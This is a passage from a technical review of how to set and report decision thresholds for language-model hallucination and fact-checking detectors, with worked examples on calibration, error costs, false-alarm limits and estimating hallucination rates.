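AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a badly calibrated classifier can have a high AUROC, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes. The areas under both curves also don't directly show which threshold to choose, as *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) points out. A user without labels may have no way to find a good threshold, even when they know one exists.

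*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes a harsher criticism, from medical statistics. It argues that the rates on a ROC curve are irrelevant to choosing a treatment because they give the chance of a positive prediction for a patient who is ill, while a doctor needs the chance of illness given the prediction. This is too harsh on the curve itself, since anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate the chance of illness from the rates at a given threshold. But it is a fair objection to AUROC, which includes neither the prevalence nor a threshold.

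A detector in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) illustrates this objection. It had an AUROC of 0.693 on multiple-choice science questions, with lower scores suggesting wrong answers. According to normal curves fitted to its scores, a threshold of zero would flag 56.9 percent of the wrong answers and 29.7 percent of the correct ones. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, so 85.2 percent of the flagged answers would be wrong. If only a tenth of the answers were wrong and the two flagging rates stayed the same, about 18 percent of the flagged answers would be wrong, but AUROC would still be 0.693.

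## Thresholds fixed in advance or set for a purpose

Instead of picking the threshold with the best F1 or balanced accuracy on each dataset, an evaluator can fix it in advance, use one tuned threshold for all datasets, or choose it for the scorer's intended use, such as keeping false claims out of a document. A threshold that works well for classifying claims can work poorly for another use. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) used a scorer to estimate how often language models hallucinate in news summaries. Tuning its threshold for balanced accuracy raised the average error of the estimate from 3.9 to 14.8 percentage points.

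### The case for the midpoint

*MiniCheck* puts the threshold at the midpoint of each scorer's range,

t = (lowest possible score + highest possible score) / 2

Its developers wanted checkers that people could apply to many new tasks without tuning, and a benchmark that tunes a threshold on every dataset doesn't test for that. They add that small changes to the threshold matter little in practice, because most fact-checkers return scores near the ends of their range. A fixed threshold also uses no labels, so it can't overfit to a particular validation set.

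The main objection is that the midpoint depends on the scale of the scores, which is often arbitrary. Replacing every score on a 0-to-1 scale with its square root leaves the range, the order of the claims, AUROC and the best tuned F1 unchanged, but a score of 0.3 becomes 0.55 and passes a threshold of 0.5. Log-likelihoods have no midpoint because they have no lower limit. SummaC-Conv gained 9.2 points of balanced accuracy from tuning, which shows that a badly placed midpoint can lower accuracy considerably.

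The objection is weaker for a model trained directly to tell supported claims from unsupported ones, as the MiniCheck models were. Their training penalises a low probability for the correct label, which pushes the scores towards real probabilities, at least for claims like those in the training data. In the two sets of synthetic training examples, 42 and 65 percent of the claims were unsupported, so the classes were roughly balanced. With balanced classes, a probability above 0.5 means a claim looks more like the supported examples than the unsupported ones. Accepting such claims maximises balanced accuracy at any prevalence, which may partly explain why 0.5 suited these models so well on a benchmark that uses balanced accuracy. The best threshold for F1 changes with prevalence, so this is no reason to expect 0.5 to suit F1.

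### Calibrating the scores first

If 0.5 is arbitrary because the scores aren't probabilities, the evaluator can turn them into probabilities. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples:

P(supported) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x))

Here x is the raw score, and the fitting procedure chooses β₀ and β₁ so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Suppose it returns β₀ = −6 and β₁ = 10. A raw score of 0.5 then becomes a probability of 0.27, and 0.7 becomes 0.73. The probability reaches 0.5 at a raw score of 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the calibrated scores gives the same labels as a cut-off of 0.6 on the raw ones.

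Calibration therefore answers the objection only for someone who has labels, and it is another way of using them to set the threshold. It may be steadier than a search for the best F1 on a small validation set, because the curve is fitted to all the examples instead of the few near the cut-off, provided the true relationship roughly matches the curve's shape. The resulting probabilities are also useful for choosing other thresholds. But a curve fitted on one dataset may not hold on another. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, overconfidence varied more with the dataset than with the model.

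*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the standard curve with more flexible ones. The flexible curves gave a clearly better ROC curve for the scores of DeepEval, an open-source evaluation tool. The standard curve never changes the order of the scores, so the flexible ones must have changed it. A higher DeepEval score therefore didn't always mean a more faithful answer, and no single threshold on the raw score can correct for that.

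### Checking nearby thresholds

An evaluator who fixes a threshold can check how much the result depends on it by also reporting F1 at slightly lower and higher values. For the ten claims used throughout, moving the threshold by 0.05 gives:

| Threshold | F1 at 0.05 lower | F1 | F1 at 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, fixed in advance | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| 0.855, tuned for F1 | 0.727 | 0.800 | 0.667 |

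None of the ten claims scores between 0.31 and 0.65, so moving the fixed threshold within that range doesn't change F1. The tuned threshold sits among closely spaced scores, and a small shift lowers F1 by more than the 0.03 that tuning added. A stable F1 isn't necessarily a good one, because the check covers only nearby thresholds and the best threshold for these claims is far from 0.5.

Some studies apply a threshold to the reference labels as well as to the detector's scores. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* introduces TokenHD, a detector that scores every token of an answer and flags tokens that score above 0.5. The reference labels come from averaging annotations by GPT-5 and o3, and a token counts as hallucinated if its average is above 0.5. Changing the detector's threshold affects only that detector's decisions, while changing the label threshold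 affects which tokens are positives, and so the prevalence, for every detector in the comparison. A sensitivity check should therefore vary the two thresholds separately.

### One tuned threshold for every task

A shared threshold uses some labels but doesn't adapt to each dataset. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* sets one threshold per detector using 100 pairs of statements, each about a different video that isn't in the test set. The test pairs cover question answering, captioning and eight kinds of error, from a wrong object to a wrong order of events. Tuning a separate threshold for each kind of error would have left only about a dozen validation pairs per threshold.

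Overall accuracy, the study's main measure, counts a pair only if both labels are right. Since every pair has one statement of each kind, the published rates also give balanced accuracy and F1. In the table, "true" is the positive class for F1:

| Detector | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-S | 47.8% | 56.9% | 7.3% | 52.3% | 0.50 |
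| EMScore | 66.6% | 37.1% | 6.5% | 51.9% | 0.58 |
| Owl-Con | 67.5% | 59.3% | 33.1% | 63.4% | 0.65 |
| FIFA | 44.3% | 88.9% | 34.6% | 66.6% | 0.57 |

FIFA has the highest overall accuracy and balanced accuracy of the four but the third-highest F1. All four have a lower F1 than the 0.667 that a detector would get by accepting everything. The researchers tuned the thresholds for overall accuracy, so these F1 scores are weak evidence of what the detectors could reach with thresholds chosen for F1.

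With a shared threshold, PAC-S and EMScore gave both statements in a pair the same label about 90 percent of the time. Both metrics compare numerical representations of the text and the video, and changing one detail in a sentence probably moves the score much less than switching to another video does. A separate threshold for each task wouldn't solve this either, because the scores shift from one video to the next.

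The general-purpose models in the study gave verdicts and had no threshold to tune. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached an overall accuracy of 83.6 percent. The specialised detectors had labelled examples and still scored 49 points lower, so tuning can't explain the gap.

### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

How heavily F1 weights false positives relative to false negatives depends on the scorer and the dataset. Someone who knows how bad each kind of error is for them can use their own weights to set the threshold instead.

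Let s be a claim's calibrated score, A the cost of accepting an unsupported claim and R the cost of rejecting a supported one, with no cost for correct decisions. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − s) · A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of s · R. Accepting is cheaper if

(1 − s) · A < s · R

which rearranges to

s > A / (A + R)

If a program automatically deletes the claims it rejects, and letting a false claim through is nine times as bad as deleting a true one, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. For calibrated scores, this threshold doesn't depend on prevalence or on how good the scorer is. Maximising F1 for "supported" never puts the threshold above 0.5, which is too low for anyone who considers letting a false claim through worse than deleting a true one.

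If the scores aren't calibrated, the evaluator can run the usual search on validation data and keep the threshold with the lowest total cost. For the earlier set of 900 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the options compare as follows:

| Decision rule | False claims kept | True claims deleted | Total cost if A = R = 1 | Total cost if A = 9, R = 1 | F1 for "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
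| Accept everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0.947 |
| Lower threshold | 50 | 90 | 140 | 540 | 0.920 |
| Higher threshold | 20 | 180 | 200 | 360 | 0.878 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the rules rank in the same order as they do by F1, and accepting everything is best. If accepting a false claim is weighted nine times as heavily as deleting a true one, the higher threshold is best, although it has the lowest F1 of the three rules that accept any claims. It is better than the lower threshold whenever the ratio is above three. Users who can't give an exact ratio may still know whether theirs is above or below three.

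A threshold on raw scores needs rechecking when prevalence changes, even if the relative weights of the errors don't. Suppose only half of 1,000 claims were supported and the error rates stayed the same. With false acceptances weighted nine times as heavily as false rejections, the higher threshold would give a total loss of 1,000, compared with 500 for rejecting every claim. If the scores were recalibrated for the new data, the threshold would remain at 0.9, but fewer claims would reach it.

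Published balanced accuracies aren't enough to make this choice. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to experts' questions, Godbole and Jia found balanced accuracies of 60.8 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 60.0 percent for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of the MiniCheck models described earlier. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 46.9 percent of the unsupported claims and rejected 31.5 percent of the supported ones. For Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, those rates were 33.2 and 46.8 percent, so it would be the better choice for someone mainly worried about accepting unsupported claims. Godbole and Jia recommend reporting both rates because how much each error matters differs between users.

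### From risk tolerance to a threshold

Many organisations find it easier to state a limit on errors than a cost. Sarmah and colleagues, who work at the investment firm BlackRock, adapt a procedure from the way financial firms manage the risks of their models:

1. Describe the application and what could go wrong, and find out how much risk the people responsible will tolerate. Questionnaires or hypothetical trade-offs between errors may help.
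2. Turn that tolerance into a number. In their example, a firm that accepts 5 percent hallucination needs a "confidence level" of 95 percent.
3. Collect questions, source texts and answers that resemble real use, and have people label the answers.
4. Choose a threshold that meets the target on part of the data and check it on the rest, preferably with cross-validation.

They don't specify how to measure risk tolerance in the first step, which may be the hardest part. For the last step they suggest several statistical methods, and they tested some of them on HaluBench, a dataset of questions, source texts and answers with human labels. Three open-source tools (UpTrain, DeepEval and RAGAS) used GPT-4o mini to score each answer from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to its source. Removing very short answers and those that some of the tools couldn't score left 7,703.

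The simplest method with usable results looks for a threshold that accepts a target share of the good answers. This table gives the thresholds, with the share of good answers accepted in brackets:

| Target | UpTrain | DeepEval | RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 (81.6%) | 0.49 (80.5%) | 0.67 (85.0%) |
| 90% | 0.50 (93.2%) | 0.20 (90.9%) | 0.50 (93.6%) |
| 95% | 0.33 (95.9%) | 0 (100%) | 0.31 (95.1%) |
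| 97.5% | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) |
| 99% | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) |

At the two highest targets, the threshold is zero for every tool, so the checker accepts every answer. This is probably because each tool gave a few percent of the good answers a score of exactly zero. A threshold low enough to accept those answers also accepts all the others.

The table also shows that "confidence" is used inconsistently. In the second step of the procedure, a higher confidence level means less tolerance for hallucination, but in the table it means accepting more of the good answers, which makes the threshold more lenient. A firm that asked for 99 percent because it feared hallucinations would get a checker that catches none. Another suggested method sets the threshold at the point on a ROC curve where the false positive rate is 5 percent, which limits the share of hallucinated answers that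 pass. This is closer to what the firm wanted, but it does not set a limit on the share of accepted answers that are hallucinated.

Sarmah and colleagues favour conformal prediction, which can return both labels when the score doesn't clearly favour one. The method first calibrates the scores. For a target of 95 percent, it then uses separate labelled answers to set a minimum probability that about 95 percent of the correct labels meet. A new answer gets every label whose probability meets that minimum.

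With UpTrain's scores and the most flexible calibration curve, a target of 80 percent left 15 percent of the answers with both labels. At 95 percent, the labels included the correct one for 98.4 percent of the answers, but 63 percent of the answers got both. With RAGAS's scores and a target of 99 percent, every answer got both labels. Leaving answers undecided is more useful than setting a threshold of zero, because a person can review them, but these results also show that the scores are too coarse or too weak for a strict target.

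### Limiting false alarms

Another common limit is on false alarms, the supported claims that a checker flags. To hold them to 5 percent, the evaluator sets the threshold so that 5 percent of the supported validation claims score below it. This requires no unsupported examples, which helps when those are rare. The limit holds only approximately on new data. With 100 supported validation claims, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 7 percent.

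Even with a low false alarm rate, most flags can be wrong if unsupported claims are rare. If 10 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a checker that flags 5 percent of supported claims and half of the unsupported ones raises about 50 false alarms and catches 5 errors. A minimum precision, like the one in *HALT-RAG*, directly limits the share of flags that are wrong, but the threshold that meets it has to be set again when the share of unsupported claims changes.

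Whoever sets the limit also has to specify whether it applies to claims or to whole answers. If a checker flags an answer whenever it flags any claim in it, and its errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 5 percent per claim means that it flags 40 percent of flawless ten-claim answers.

Holding false alarms at the same level can make comparisons between detectors fairer. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports F1 for "hallucinated" tokens only on answers that contain errors, along with the share of tokens in error-free answers that each detector correctly leaves unflagged. On Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, the smallest and largest versions of the TokenHD detector had F1 scores of 63.6 and 64.6 percent at a threshold of 0.5. But the smallest flagged 5.2 percent of the tokens in error-free answers and the largest 1.3 percent, and this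 F1 does not count those false alarms. When the researchers compare training methods, they hold the share of correctly unflagged tokens at about 96 percent for every version and then compare F1.

No single threshold suits every reader, so evaluators can publish a table of results at several. The most useful columns are the true and false positive rates, because a reader who knows the prevalence in their own data can use them to work out F1, the expected cost and the share of flags that are correct. The main comparison by Sarmah and colleagues gives thresholds at five levels but, for most methods, reports only recall alongside them, so a reader can't tell how many hallucinated answers would pass.

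### Thresholds for estimating an error rate

Sometimes a developer needs to know only how many claims are unsupported, not which ones, for example to see whether a new model hallucinates less than the old one or whether a task still leaves room for improvement. The obvious estimate is the share of claims that the checker flags.

This estimate can be far off, and balanced accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the error. Godbole and Jia tested GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RBTA on summaries of interviews, where their balanced accuracies were 68.5 and 68.8 percent. For one of the systems that wrote the summaries, human annotators found 19.2 percent of the claims unsupported, while GPT-4 Turbo estimated 6.3 percent and MiniCheck-RBTA 31.4 percent. The gap was wider for whole summaries, which were counted as unsupported if they contained any unsupported claim. According to the annotators, 49.0 percent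 of the summaries were unsupported, while GPT-4 Turbo estimated 19.2 percent and MiniCheck-RBTA 78.8 percent.

The share of claims a checker flags matches the true share of unsupported claims only if the checker misses as many unsupported claims as it wrongly flags supported ones. A threshold chosen for classification may not meet this condition. In the example with 1,000 claims, 10 percent are unsupported. The lower threshold flags 50 unsupported and 90 supported claims, which gives an estimate of 14 percent. The higher threshold flags 80 unsupported and 180 supported claims, which gives a worse estimate of 26 percent but raises balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80. Balanced accuracy treats missing 20 percent of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagging 20 percent of the supported ones as equally bad, although the first is 20 claims and the second is 180.

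Godbole and Jia tested whether tuning the threshold could improve the estimates, using Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on RAGTruth, which contains texts by six language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They tuned the threshold on labelled claims from one model, estimated the hallucination rates of the other five, and repeated this for each of the six. One version of the tuning made the estimated hallucination rate of the labelled model as accurate as possible, and another maximised balanced accuracy.

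They also tried a correction called adjusted counts, which leaves the threshold alone. With "unsupported" as the positive class, the corrected rate is

(share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

limited to values between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a checker catches 70 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of supported ones. If it flags 17 percent of a model's claims, the corrected rate is 0.07 / 0.60, or 11.7 percent. The correction needs only labels, so it also works for judges that return verdicts without scores.

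These are the average errors in percentage points, with the average worst case in brackets:

| Part of RAGTruth | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned for the estimate | Tuned for balanced accuracy | Adjusted counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 (6.1) | 1.9 (4.0) | 14.8 (19.6) | 15.3 (21.5) |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 (5.9) | 2.3 (5.0) | 10.2 (18.8) | 10.5 (18.8) |
| MARCO (question answering) | 14.4 (22.3) | 3.4 (6.7) | 20.2 (27.9) | 7.2 (12.1) |
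| Yelp (text written from data) | 15.4 (29.7) | 6.0 (13.1) | 19.3 (31.2) | 26.9 (43.7) |

On all four parts, tuning for the estimate reduced the average error and tuning for balanced accuracy increased it. The untuned errors were large compared with the actual rates of unsupported claims. On MARCO, for example, no model had more than 8.4 percent unsupported claims, but the estimates were off by 14.4 points on average.

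The errors are partly due to having too few unsupported examples. Less than 1 percent of the claims in GPT-3.5 Turbo's CNN/Daily Mail summaries were unsupported. Tuning for balanced accuracy on those summaries gave an average error of 37.0 points, and adjusted counts gave 65.6. The adjusted-count correction is fragile because it divides by TPR − FPR. In the example above, if a few unrepresentative examples lowered the estimated true positive rate from 70 to 20 percent, the corrected rate would jump from 11.7 to 70 percent. Godbole and Jia advise against taking the labels for this method from the model with the fewest errors.

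Their detailed results allow a comparison without the two GPT models, which made few errors on any of the four parts. These are the average errors when the labels came only from the Llama and Mistral models:

| Part of RAGTruth | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned for the estimate | Tuned for balanced accuracy | Adjusted counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.8 | 1.9 | 12.3 | 2.0 |
| Recent news summaries | 2.8 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
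| MARCO (question answering) | 13.4 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Yelp (text written from data) | 14.4 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 |

Tuning for balanced accuracy still makes the estimates much worse on both kinds of summary, but it makes no difference on MARCO and halves the error on Yelp. Adjusted counts now improve on the untuned threshold on every part except recent news. Tuning for the estimate is best on all four parts in both tables, so that finding doesn't depend on which models supplied the labels, though it comes from a single scorer and a single benchmark.

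A threshold tuned this way can still be useless for finding the unsupported claims. A checker that flagged 100 of the 1,000 claims at random would correctly estimate the rate at 10 percent, but about 90 of its flags would be wrong.

Godbole and Jia didn't tune for F1, so their results don't show how doing so would affect the estimates. The example with 1,000 claims suggests that the choice of positive class would matter. Of the two thresholds, the lower one, with an estimate of 14 percent, gives the higher F1 for "supported", while the higher one, with an estimate of 26 percent, gives the higher F1 for "unsupported". F1 for "supported" is higher still when the checker accepts every claim, which makes the estimated rate zero.
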